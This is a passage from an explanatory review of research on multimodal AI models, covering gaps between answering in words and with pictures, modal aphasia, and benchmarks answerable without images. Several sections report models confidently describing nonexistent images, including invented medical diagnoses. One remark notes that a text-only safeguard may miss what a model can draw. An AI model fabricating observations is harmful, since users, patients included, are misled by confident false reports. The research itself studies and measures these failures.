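Some evidence goes against even that. Training models to understand images improved their image generation, and images changed how a model handled text. Tong and colleagues also trained models on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of either text, captioned images or video without captions. Each model answered questions about images better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions. The benefit of video cannot be due to language. The tests also favour language, since a model has to answer nearly all of them in words.

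It is difficult to say how much of an ability comes from any one source of data, even with perfect experiments. Suppose a model scores 10 with neither text nor images in its training, 30 with text only, 20 with images only and 60 with both. Text adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it is added to images. Images add 10 points if they come first and 30 if they are added to text. Averaging over the two orders gives text 30 points and images 20. But 20 of the 50 points gained appear only when the model has both, and any way of dividing those between text and images is a convention.

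Real data make it harder to separate what text and images each contribute, because the sources overlap. Captions are text, and web pages describe things people have seen. The Meta experiments that added text to a fixed amount of image data measured the benefit of text when images were already present. That benefit includes any gain that depends on having both.

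## Does one model's knowledge carry over between words and pictures?

Experiments with training data show which kinds of data improve an ability, but not whether a trained model can use the same piece of knowledge in either form. The direct way to find out is to ask it the same question once in words and once with pictures. The two versions have to be equivalent, which is hard because the word "dog" covers every dog, while a picture always shows a particular one.

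### Exam questions with pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and replaces some of the words with pictures. For example, a model might see a picture of aces or a gas tank in the middle of a sentence instead of the words. A model's modality gap is the number of percentage points of accuracy it loses when the questions include pictures.

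To build the test, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash pick out words that a picture could replace, and an image generator drew them. Gemini then rejected pictures that did not fit the sentence. The researchers kept only questions that Gemini got right with the chosen words and wrong without them. Finally, Gemini wrote a caption for every picture and had to answer each question correctly with the captions in place of the chosen words. This left 1,516 questions with 6,946 pictures.

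All 42 models did worse with pictures, by an average of 19.6 points. The drop ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. The reasoning models are also stronger in general, so pairs from the same family make a cleaner comparison. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had gaps of 18.4 and 21.1 points in their ordinary versions and 10.9 and 12.0 in their reasoning versions. Telling the ordinary versions to think step by step had mixed results, widening one gap by about three points and narrowing the other by about as much.

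Pictures take up many more tokens than words, and that alone might confuse a model. Hua and colleagues therefore restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. The accuracy of nine models stayed within one point of their text-only results. The researchers also replaced each word with an image of the written word. This lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7 points for seven of the nine models, a small part of the whole gap. Most of the loss appeared only when the image showed the thing itself. The two exceptions were weaker models that already failed at reading. One of them, LLaVA-OV-7B, fell from 71.0 to 31.5 percent.

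### Could the choice of questions inflate the gap?

Every question in the test is one that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in words, but no filter required any model to answer it correctly with pictures. This selection can produce a gap between the word and picture scores even when a model knows the same amount in both forms. Suppose a model knows none of the answers to 100 four-option questions. It gets about 25 right in words by guessing, and those 25 pass the filter. If it guesses again on the picture versions, it gets only about six of the 25 right, and so seems to know much less with pictures than with words.

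Hua and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving Gemini 2.0 Flash out of the comparison, since other models would guess correctly by luck on different questions. Requiring a second correct answer, with captions, also removes some lucky guesses. When the team rebuilt the test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the filter, nine models ranked in the same order. But the gap grew for eight of them, from 4.2 to 7.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash and from 5.7 to 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking therefore seems reliable, but the size of any one gap is uncertain by several points.

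The deletion filter deliberately widens the gap by removing questions that a model can answer without the replaced words, so the figures describe questions that depend on the pictures. The loss would probably be smaller in everyday use, where many words in a question are dispensable. On a subset of 376 questions, models were 4.6 points less accurate on average with photographs from the web than with generated pictures, which are less cluttered.

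Some of the pictures are also ambiguous to people. Two people chose the right concept from four options for 92.0 and 89.2 percent of 213 pictures. If someone misread 8 percent of the pictures and the errors were independent, they would misread at least one picture in about a third of the questions, though they could often correct the mistake from the rest of the sentence. Hua and colleagues did not have people answer the full questions in both versions, so the human gap is unknown. A gap of 4 to 8 points, like those of the best models, might be no larger than a person's, but a gap of 30 points is much harder to explain by ambiguous pictures.

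### Larger models depend less on the format

Sceptics rely on the premise that scale doesn't help close the gap. Hua and colleagues found that, among open models whose training computation is known, ten times as much computation was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller. They conclude that scale does little.

The raw gap hides some of the improvement, however, because a weak model has little accuracy to lose. The measure of dependence introduced earlier, $D$, corrects for this by dividing the gap by the model's margin over guessing. With guessing at 25 percent, the published accuracies give these values:

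| Model | In words (%) | With pictures (%) | Gap (points) | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 46.0 | 25.9 | 20.1 | 0.96 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 75.6 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 0.74 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 92.0 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 92.6 | 5.8 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 88.4 | 4.1 | 0.06 |

The smallest InternVL2.5 model has the smallest gap of the three only because its score drops almost to guessing. $D$ halves between the smallest model and the largest, and it also falls with size in every other open family that the team tested at several sizes. In *VisTIRA*, Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026) also report a smaller gap in larger models, on mathematics problems typeset as images. Scale therefore reduces the dependence on format, but a 78-billion-parameter model still loses half its margin over guessing.

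A model's gap on one test is also a poor guide to its gap on another. Hua and colleagues compared their results with those from SEAM, a test that presents chess positions, molecules, music and graphs both in standard notation and as diagrams. For the eight models in both tests, the correlation between the gaps was practically zero. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 14.8 points lower on Hua and colleagues' test when pictures replaced words, but about 5 points higher on SEAM with diagrams than with notation.

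### When the picture is a page of text

Researchers can avoid ambiguous pictures by using an image of the question's text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same questions presented as typed text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. The results for each model include only questions that it transcribed from the image without error. Depending on the model, answers were the same in all three formats for 6.6 to 90.7 percent of these questions.

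The bottom of that range mostly reflects weak models. A model that guessed at random each time among four options would give three matching answers 6.25 percent of the time. The top is more informative, because even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, failed in at least one format on 8.7 percent of the questions it could solve in another. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with images, since a model might also get one of three typed wordings of a question wrong. Such errors are less likely to explain why most models did better when the text in the image was coloured, especially red or yellow, than when it was black. Van Sprang and colleagues also found more consistent answers in models whose embeddings of words and images were more alike, which fits the earlier evidence on mismatched representations.

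*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the lost accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6 percent on typed questions and 30.7 percent on images of the same questions. But when the researchers had it transcribe each image and then solve the transcription as a separate question, it scored 94.8 percent, so it could read the images.

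The model showed much less working when questions came as images. In tests by Sun and colleagues, its answers averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for images. Suppose the problem is "A shop sells 14 boxes of 12 pens, and customers return 30 pens. How many stay sold?" Such a model writes out 14 × 12 = 168 and then 168 − 30 = 138 when the problem is typed, but it may write down a number straight away when the problem is an image. Sun and colleagues classified 4,195 errors and found that calculation mistakes made up 11.1 percent of those with typed input and 16.7 percent of those with images. The shares of factual and logical errors hardly changed.

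Results from van Sprang and colleagues indirectly support this diagnosis. The researchers told every model to reason step by step in every format, and most of the stronger models lost only a point or two with images on similar school mathematics. But the diagnosis doesn't explain everything. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored about 95 percent on GSM8K with everything typed or everything in the image, but 4.5 percent with the instruction typed and the problem in the image. The mixed format probably changed the model's style of answer rather than its ability to interpret the problem, since it scored well in both other formats.

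Van Sprang and colleagues found that font had no clear effect, while Sun and colleagues found that it could change accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting the worst. The most likely reason for the difference is that van Sprang's team excluded every question that a model misread, and misreading is the main way an unusual font can lower accuracy.

All five models that Sun and colleagues tested on questions about scientific papers did better with images of the pages than with the plain text. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9 percent with text to 77.3 percent with images. On Wikipedia articles, however, it fell from 97.5 percent with text to 71.7 percent with images. The researchers attribute the gains to the many documents in the models' training data. If they are right, part of the modality gap comes from unfamiliarity with a particular kind of image. Performance would still depend on whether the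 input is text or an image, but that dependence would vary with the training data developers collected.

### Training that narrows the gap

If a model skips the reasoning steps only because the question is an image, training should fix that. Sun and colleagues recorded a model's own solutions to typed problems, kept the correct ones, and trained the model to produce the same solutions when the problems came as images. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of GSM8K problems rose from 30.7 to 92.7 percent, and the gap between its accuracy on typed problems and on images shrank from 62.9 points to 1.4. The team trained only the language model, keeping the vision encoder frozen, so the improvement can't have come from better perception.

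The training also helped with subjects it did not cover. After training only on school mathematics, InternVL3-8B improved from 33.9 to 68.0 percent on images of MMLU questions, which range from law to virology. One would expect this gain if the model had learned a general habit of writing out its reasoning.

Khaki and colleagues tried a different remedy, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve problems shown in images by writing and running short programs. Its accuracy rose from 58.8 to 61.0 percent on typeset problems and from 32.5 to 38.0 percent on photographs of real homework. When it was trained on the same problems with ordinary written solutions, its accuracy was only 58.1 and 34.2 percent, respectively. A separate program that transcribed the image helped smaller models more than larger ones.

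The remedy has been less complete for pictures of things. Hua and colleagues took about 117,000 requests from a collection used to train chatbots, swapped some of the words for pictures, and trained Qwen2-VL-7B on them. This reduced the model's gap from 23.2 points to 16.7, while training a copy on the same requests in words widened it to 26.8. In InternVL3-8B, the same method cut the gap from 30.3 to 23.0 points, almost entirely by raising accuracy with pictures.

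Training on one kind of image helped little with the other. Training on pictures of things raised accuracy at reading words in photographs from 90.0 to 92.0 percent, a smaller gain than training on photographed words produced. Training on photographed words did not improve accuracy on pictures of things, which fell slightly from 44.7 to 43.9 percent.

### Nine film posters

These tests all show the model a picture. Unified models, which also generate images, let researchers compare what a model draws from memory with what it describes from memory. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They never showed it the posters. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a list of requirements for each poster and graded the drawing and the description against it, and the researchers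 checked its work.

A model can sometimes draw something accurately but fail to describe it in words. Aerni and colleagues call this modal aphasia, after the loss of language that can follow brain damage. For example, ChatGPT drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly. But when it described the poster in words, it wrote that Harry holds a lit wand, when he actually holds a sword, and it included Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appear. Overall, the descriptions failed 45 percent of the requirements and the drawings about 6 percent.

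The scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Whenever a description or drawing contained an invented character, the graders added "this character is absent" to the list of requirements. Only the descriptions contained invented characters, so every requirement added this way was one that the drawings met and the descriptions failed. Without those requirements, the descriptions failed 43 of 122 in one round of grading, or 35 percent, and the drawings failed 6, or 5 percent. The researchers also picked the best drawing when ChatGPT offered more than one. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a sevenfold difference.

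A more serious doubt is whether one model did both tasks. OpenAI does not disclose how ChatGPT produced these images, and its later flagship, GPT-6 Astra, uses separate models to generate images. Aerni and colleagues argue that GPT-5 must share some representation between text and images, because it can edit a picture accurately over several messages. But if a second network stored what the posters looked like, the result would show only that two models contain different information.

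### Invented faces and invented words

The controlled experiments remove this doubt. Aerni and colleagues trained only the language model inside two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, and froze every other part. Whatever the models learned therefore had to be stored in the same weights that produce their text.

In one experiment, models learned to draw 600 artificial faces from invented names, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five options for accessories. Given a name, the models drew a face with mostly the right features. When asked multiple-choice questions about the same features, such as hair colour, they did barely better than guessing, at around 20 percent, even though multiple choice should have been easier than describing the face freely.

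A model might reproduce a face as a memorised pattern of pixels, with nothing in it that corresponds to "red hair". The other experiment tested for this. Four invented words described each picture, one for the shape, one for its position, one for the background colour and one for the background pattern. The models trained on 672 of the 840 possible combinations and then drew the remaining 168 with high accuracy, so they had evidently learned what each word contributes to a picture. But they mostly failed when asked what the words meant, such as which real colour "pectatinul" stood for. Janus-Pro put shapes in the correct position in about 97 percent of its drawings, but it named the position correctly less often than it would have by guessing. It did a little better with the words for shapes, naming about 23 percent correctly against 14 percent for guessing.

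The models had been trained to draw from these words but never to explain them. Language models show a similar weakness within text alone, where a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". Aerni and colleagues note that modal aphasia may be a case of this, since web pages often show a film's title next to its poster but seldom next to a description of the poster. On this view, the model stores a fact in the direction it learned it, which causes problems within text as well as between words and pictures. This explanation is no more favourable to the models, because a general learner should be able to use a fact in either direction.

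Brief later training is not the whole explanation either. In the experiments with yellow objects described earlier, models that learned text and images together from scratch also could not answer questions about colours they had learned to draw.

Aerni and colleagues conjecture that models will need to picture a concept as part of their reasoning before they can describe it. Telling ChatGPT to visualise the poster first did not help, but ChatGPT could not produce an image while reasoning. They also warn that a safeguard that works only on text may not cover what a model can draw.

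### Facts that appear only in pictures

A year later, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the conjecture in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* They invented 350 facts in seven categories, such as the number on a player's jersey, the shape of a badge or the title of a book. Each fact appeared in about 25 training images but not in the captions. A caption might say "Arvenbrock's jersey", while only the picture showed the number 10. They trained three unified models to generate these images, then asked them in plain text what number Arvenbrock wears.

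They then tried to help the models with extra training on questions and answers about half the facts in each category. In some of these examples, the model draws the object, describes the drawing and then answers. They tested the models on the other half. In a last variant, the models could draw before answering the test questions too.

| Model | Drawn correctly (%) | Stated correctly (%) | Stated after combined training (%) | Stated after combined training, drawing first (%) |
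|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4 | 8.9 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0 | 14.6 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

Li and colleagues describe the results before the extra help as direct but uneven transfer from images to language, which is generous. Guessing would score 16.0 percent on average, and two of the three models did worse. The best result was SenseNova-U1's 68 percent on which of two countries is larger, where guessing gives 50 percent. With 50 questions, a guesser would do that well less than once in a hundred attempts, but this was one of a dozen such comparisons. The same model drew the right shirt number 88 percent of the time but never stated it.

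The gains from the combined training are more convincing. The comparison is rough, because the scores before training cover all 350 facts and the scores after it cover only the untaught half. GLM-Omni went from 20 to 64 percent on shapes and from 0 to 40 percent on the arrangement of stripes on flags. Training on text questions and answers alone had raised neither score. When the team kept the combined examples but did not train the model on the images in them, its average was 13.7 percent instead of 26.9, so learning to draw was important to the gains.

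After the combined training, accuracy on shirt numbers and book titles stayed at zero for all three models. Drawing first raised accuracy on shirt numbers to 4, 36 and 20 percent but left book titles at zero. This partly supports the conjecture, since a model can state some facts only after it has drawn them and can look at the result. Even so, the models answered many more questions wrongly than they drew wrongly.

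### Do people have the same gap?

People can also know something in one form and not in another. Most of us could recognise an old neighbour in a crowd but would struggle to describe her nose. Aerni and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which describing a visual memory in words made people worse at recognising what they had seen. Patients with optic aphasia can see and recognise an object but can't name it by sight. People without visual imagery seem to manage by using verbal strategies. A defender of multimodal models might argue that if such gaps are compatible with general intelligence in people, they can't disprove it in models.

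Like Gopnik's objection, this reply works against a strict version of the sceptical argument, in which any dependence on form makes an ability narrow. It works less well against the measured gaps. Optic aphasia results from an injury, and it is remarkable because other people name what they see without effort. The neighbour's nose is also a poor comparison, because recognising a face is much easier than drawing it. Someone who could draw the Harry Potter poster from memory, including the sword, could surely tell us about the sword, if only by looking at the drawing.

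The difference is clearer with the invented words. A person who had learned to paint the background red whenever the instructions included "pectatinul" would hardly need training to say that the word means red. None of these studies tested people on the same tasks, so this is a judgement about how people would do. People also make mistakes when reading pictures, so the gap between people and models could well be smaller on questions that include them.

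### What a shrinking gap implies

The evidence supports the sceptics' premise that current models' abilities depend on whether a problem is presented in words or pictures. The effect ranges from a few points in the best models to most of a weak model's competence. But the evidence weakens their further premise that this dependence will last. $D$ falls as models grow, and a short round of training raised one model's score on pictured problems from 31 to 93 percent without changing how it processes images. That model could already reason about what it read in the pictures but had not been doing so. A low score with pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

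However, a model isn't general just because its failures can be fixed. In each case, developers noticed that a model failed in some format and built data to correct it, so by Chollet's standard they deserve some of the credit. A correction is stronger evidence of generality the further it extends beyond the examples used to teach it. Writing out reasoning carried over from school mathematics to a range of exam subjects. Practice with pictures of things barely helped with pictures of words. Practice at stating 25 players' shirt numbers did not enable a model to state the numbers of 25 others, which it had also learned to draw.

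In these experiments, models carried ways of working between words and pictures more easily than facts they had learned by drawing. The criticism that they are narrow is strongest for those facts and weakest for reasoning, where they failed mostly out of habit rather than inability.

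## Do scores on visual tests show that a model uses the image?

Measuring the modality gap requires two versions of the same question. Most visual benchmarks have only one, a picture with a question in words, and companies publish the score as a measure of how well a model sees. The score is a good measure of that only if the model can't reach it without the image.

Suppose a test shows a photograph of an orchard and asks, "Why has the farmer hung nets over the cherry trees?" The options are to keep out birds, to hold up the branches, to collect rainwater and to give shade. Anyone who knows a little about cherries will choose the birds without seeing the photograph, and a model can do the same with its language prior. It might also use a shortcut unrelated to cherries. If the test writers tended to make the right option the longest, a model trained on similar questions could learn to pick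 the longest option.

### Questions without their pictures

An obvious way to check whether a model uses an image is to ask about the image without providing it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put together 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described a nonexistent image more than 60 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked about an object in the sky, GPT-4.1 described Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

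Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. They distinguish it from a hallucination, in which a model adds invented details to something it received. Mirages could be harmful in medicine. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined.

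The wording of the request strongly affects how often models produce mirages. Many benchmarks instruct models to rely on the visual evidence, and with such an instruction most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps, unless the message falsely stated that it had an attachment. The medical requests also contained this false statement, which makes them a harsh test. Models also produce mirages when they receive a blank or unrelated image instead of no image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested 14 models with such images and reports mirage rates between 57.3 and 75.0 percent.

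### How guessing inflates the mirage score

An invented number plate is nearly always wrong, so it would not raise a benchmark score. To find out how much of a score depends on images, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks of images and video, with and without the visual material. If $A$ is a model's accuracy with the images and $A_0$ its accuracy without them, then

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{A_0}{A}$$

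The models' average mirage scores were between 70 and 80 percent. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical ones near the top.

These figures include lucky guesses. Say that a model answers 500 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly with the images. Without them it has no idea and guesses, which gives about 250 correct answers. Its mirage score is 50 percent, although everything it achieved beyond guessing came from the images. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing, $c$, from both numbers corrects this:

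$$\frac{A_0 - c}{A - c}$$

The model in the example then scores 0. Another model, which is 70 percent accurate with images and 50 percent accurate without them, has a mirage score of 71 percent and a corrected score of 25/45, or 56 percent.

Asadi and colleagues also claim that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy that images added. Their own figures contradict this in two cases. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9 percent without images, and images added 39.9 points. On a microscopy benchmark, it scored 32.1 percent without images, and images added 36.7 points. Even where the claim holds, guessing can be part of the reason. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so images could add at most the other half.

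Asadi and colleagues published enough detail on three benchmarks to calculate corrected scores. MMMU-Pro covers university subjects, MedXpertQA-MM medicine and MicroVQA microscopy.

| Benchmark | Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
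| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA (5 options) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA (5 options) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

Even after the correction, between a quarter and two thirds of these models' above-chance scores required no image. On all three benchmarks, the newer model scored higher than the older one with images and lower without them, so more of its score depended on the images. Its accuracy without images may be lower partly because it refused to answer, which would be the right response. Two models from one company are too few to show a trend, but these results don't support the idea that newer models merely get better at guessing without the image.

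### Why asking a model to guess misses some questions

Benchmark designers have long known that some visual questions can be answered without the picture. They often look for these questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it was less accurate than when they removed the images without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

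The researchers infer that a model works differently when it assumes an image is present, and that it then exploits hidden patterns in the questions. Alternatively, a model may simply reason less carefully when it is invited to guess. Either way, the usual check misses some of the questions that a model can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet the two Gemini models still answered nearly half of the remaining questions without images.

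Some of the patterns are specific to a benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the instructions included the benchmark's name, which suggests that it was trained on the questions or similar ones.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. The model was not given the X-rays. On questions left out of its training, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations that read as if it had examined the X-rays.

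The radiologists were at a disadvantage because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the answer is "right lower lobe" for 70 percent of the source's questions about where a shadow lies. The model can learn this in training, while a radiologist has to rely on the X-ray. The result is strong evidence that the answers can be guessed from the questions alone, but it doesn't show whether the multimodal models that took the same test used the X-rays.

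### What is left after cleaning a benchmark

Most of the study's evidence is about benchmarks rather than models. A model that could answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that models never use images. They do show that models often fail to notice, or at least to mention, that an image is missing.

For fairer comparisons, the researchers propose a cleaning method called B-Clean. Every model in the comparison first answers the questions without images. The researchers remove each question that at least one model answered correctly, then test the models with images on the rest. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0 to 67.1 percent on MMMU-Pro, from 65.5 to 41.1 percent on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5 to 15.4 percent on MicroVQA.

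The last figure is lower than guessing would give, which points to a flaw in the method. B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong from the text alone, so the model is wrong again whenever the image doesn't change its answer. The method also removes good questions. If no model could do better than guess without the image, a four-option benchmark would need no cleaning. But three models guessing independently would all miss a given question with a probability of (3/4)³, or 0.42, so B-Clean would still remove 58 percent of the questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned scores only for comparing the models involved. Some rankings changed after cleaning, but the models that swapped places ended up within about two points of each other.

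The cleaned MMMU-Pro also provides some of the best evidence that models use images. None of the three models could answer any of its 428 questions without the images, but they answered between 67 and 73 percent with them.

### Why training lets a model answer without looking

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the loss that developers minimise. For a question $Q$, an image $V$ and an answer $A$, the best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, and the difference is

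$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is once the question, or the question and the image, are known. If the text alone determines the answer to nine out of ten training questions, and the tenth has two equally likely answers that only the image can decide between, the difference is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07. A model that ignores the image would do almost as well by this measure, which fits the "vision laziness" that Meta's researchers suspected. But because the difference isn't zero, a model trained for long enough can still gain by using the image.

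Training data also usually lack blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer to one. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples. After training the adapter to match questions with the right images, they showed models each question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image of another type, and trained them to decline to answer in the last three cases. Over 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. On a benchmark not used in training, it fell from 38.0 to 5.2 percent, and accuracy changed by no more than a point.

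As a side effect, models sometimes declined to answer questions about a good image. For one model this happened in 3.5 to 25.0 percent of cases, depending on the random seed. Most of the remaining mirages occurred on wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. The models evidently needed examples of missing evidence, because the improvement did not come from general practice at refusing or from an extra loss that in theory rules out models that ignore images. Mirages, like skipping the working when a problem is given as a picture, are largely a habit that training can change. However, a model that has learned to decline blank images does not necessarily make more use of real ones.

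Benchmarks also differ widely in how much they depend on images. Ahmed and colleagues drew questions from ten areas and found that 46.1 percent could be answered correctly without the image by at least one of five commercial models. Adding the images raised accuracy by 1.2 points in one area and by 77.3 points in another.

### Looking for mirages inside a model

A model can also ignore an image it is given, which is harder to detect because the answer looks the same as one based on the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal states of two open models. They ran each model with and without the image. If the two answers agreed and used nearly the same words, they labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like. If the model had said it could not tell when the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the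 image as based on the image. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label, using pairs of reworded questions about the same image so that the classifiers could not infer the label from the topic.

For the larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, the classifiers were right this often, where a coin would be right half the time:

| What the classifier used | VQA-RAD (%) | MMMU-Pro (%) | MedXpertQA (%) |
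|---|---|---|---|
| The words of the answer | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |
| The internal state with the image | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| The change in internal state when the image was added | 96.0 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

The model's internal state contains some information about mirages that its words do not, but little outside radiology. The high figures in the last row are less impressive than they look, because Ben-Levi and colleagues made the labels by comparing the same two runs. The labels are also uncertain. If a model tends to answer that a lung is healthy and the X-ray shows a healthy lung, its answers with and without the image may match even though it used the image.

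Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers directly from the text. In the other, it internally forms something like a false image and answers from that, so cleaning up the text of benchmarks would not help. Their evidence is that the classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

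Changing the image is a more direct test than removing it, because a model that relies on patterns from its training instead of the image will then give a predictable wrong answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They gave dogs a fifth leg and birds a third, added a stripe to the Adidas logo and removed pieces from chessboards. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17 percent accuracy overall and 2 percent on questions about animals' legs. About three quarters of all answers would have been correct for the normal object.

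The same happened even with optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. Models had learned that the right answer is "equal". When Vo and colleagues made the circles actually unequal, or changed other illusions in similar ways, the models were right only 24 percent of the time.

The altered parts were visible to the models, since a simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders could tell the leg counts apart with 95 percent accuracy. Removing the background more than doubled the models' average accuracy, to 38 percent, presumably because it made the object look less familiar. Some of the pictures were also hard for people, whose accuracy under time pressure ranged from about 45 to 96 percent.

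A newer test, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), avoids that problem. It uses 554 hand-checked pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with four ears. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 98.9 percent of the normal pictures and 97.5 percent of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6 percent on the normal pictures to 49.5 percent on the altered ones. If guessing is right 25 percent of the time, the measure of dependence $D$ is 0.63 for the models and 0.02 for people. Altering a picture also changes the correct answer, but $D$ still measures how much accuracy depends on the picture being normal.

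The normal count made up 77 percent of the models' errors, whereas poor counting alone would have spread the errors over several numbers. Counting ability also mattered, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 percent when the correct answer was two to 20 percent when it was seven or more. Models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones.

The models did use these images. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed, so the models must have recognised the parrot in the picture and then recalled what parrots look like. Such use of knowledge is a sign of generality in the favourable argument, but here it overrode what the pictures showed. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

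The tendency also varies by subject. According to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93.2 percent on original images to 15.1 percent on altered ones, but its accuracy on industrial images rose from 72.6 to 85.1 percent.

### Overlapping circles and the newest models

Expectations can't explain every failure. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on seven tasks that need almost no knowledge, such as telling whether two circles overlap, which letter in a word has a ring around it and how often two lines cross. The average score was 58 percent, compared with 24 percent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 78 percent. Most models did much better when the shapes were further apart. In two small open models, a simple classifier could solve the circle and line tasks from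 the encoder's output with over 99 percent accuracy. As with the altered animals, the language models were failing to use information that the encoders had captured.

The 2024 tasks are now close to solved. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* claims leading results on both those tasks and the altered pictures by Vo and colleagues, with scores of 98.6 percent and 77.4 percent for its Seed2.0 Pro model. Another model in the comparison scored 97.5 percent on the 2024 tasks but only 50.6 percent on the altered pictures. Models have evidently improved faster at seeing fine detail than at relying on it when it contradicts expectation. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that collects scores from elsewhere, lists 83.6 percent on the altered pictures for the later Seed 2.1 Pro.

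Progress has been slower on BabyVision, a test of early visual skills designed so that language helps as little as possible. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that people score near 100 percent on most of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 percent overall and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. No model scored above 20.5 percent at counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3 percent at tracing lines through crossings, but most of the others scored zero. ByteDance reports that Seed2.0 Pro scored 60.6 percent on the whole test.

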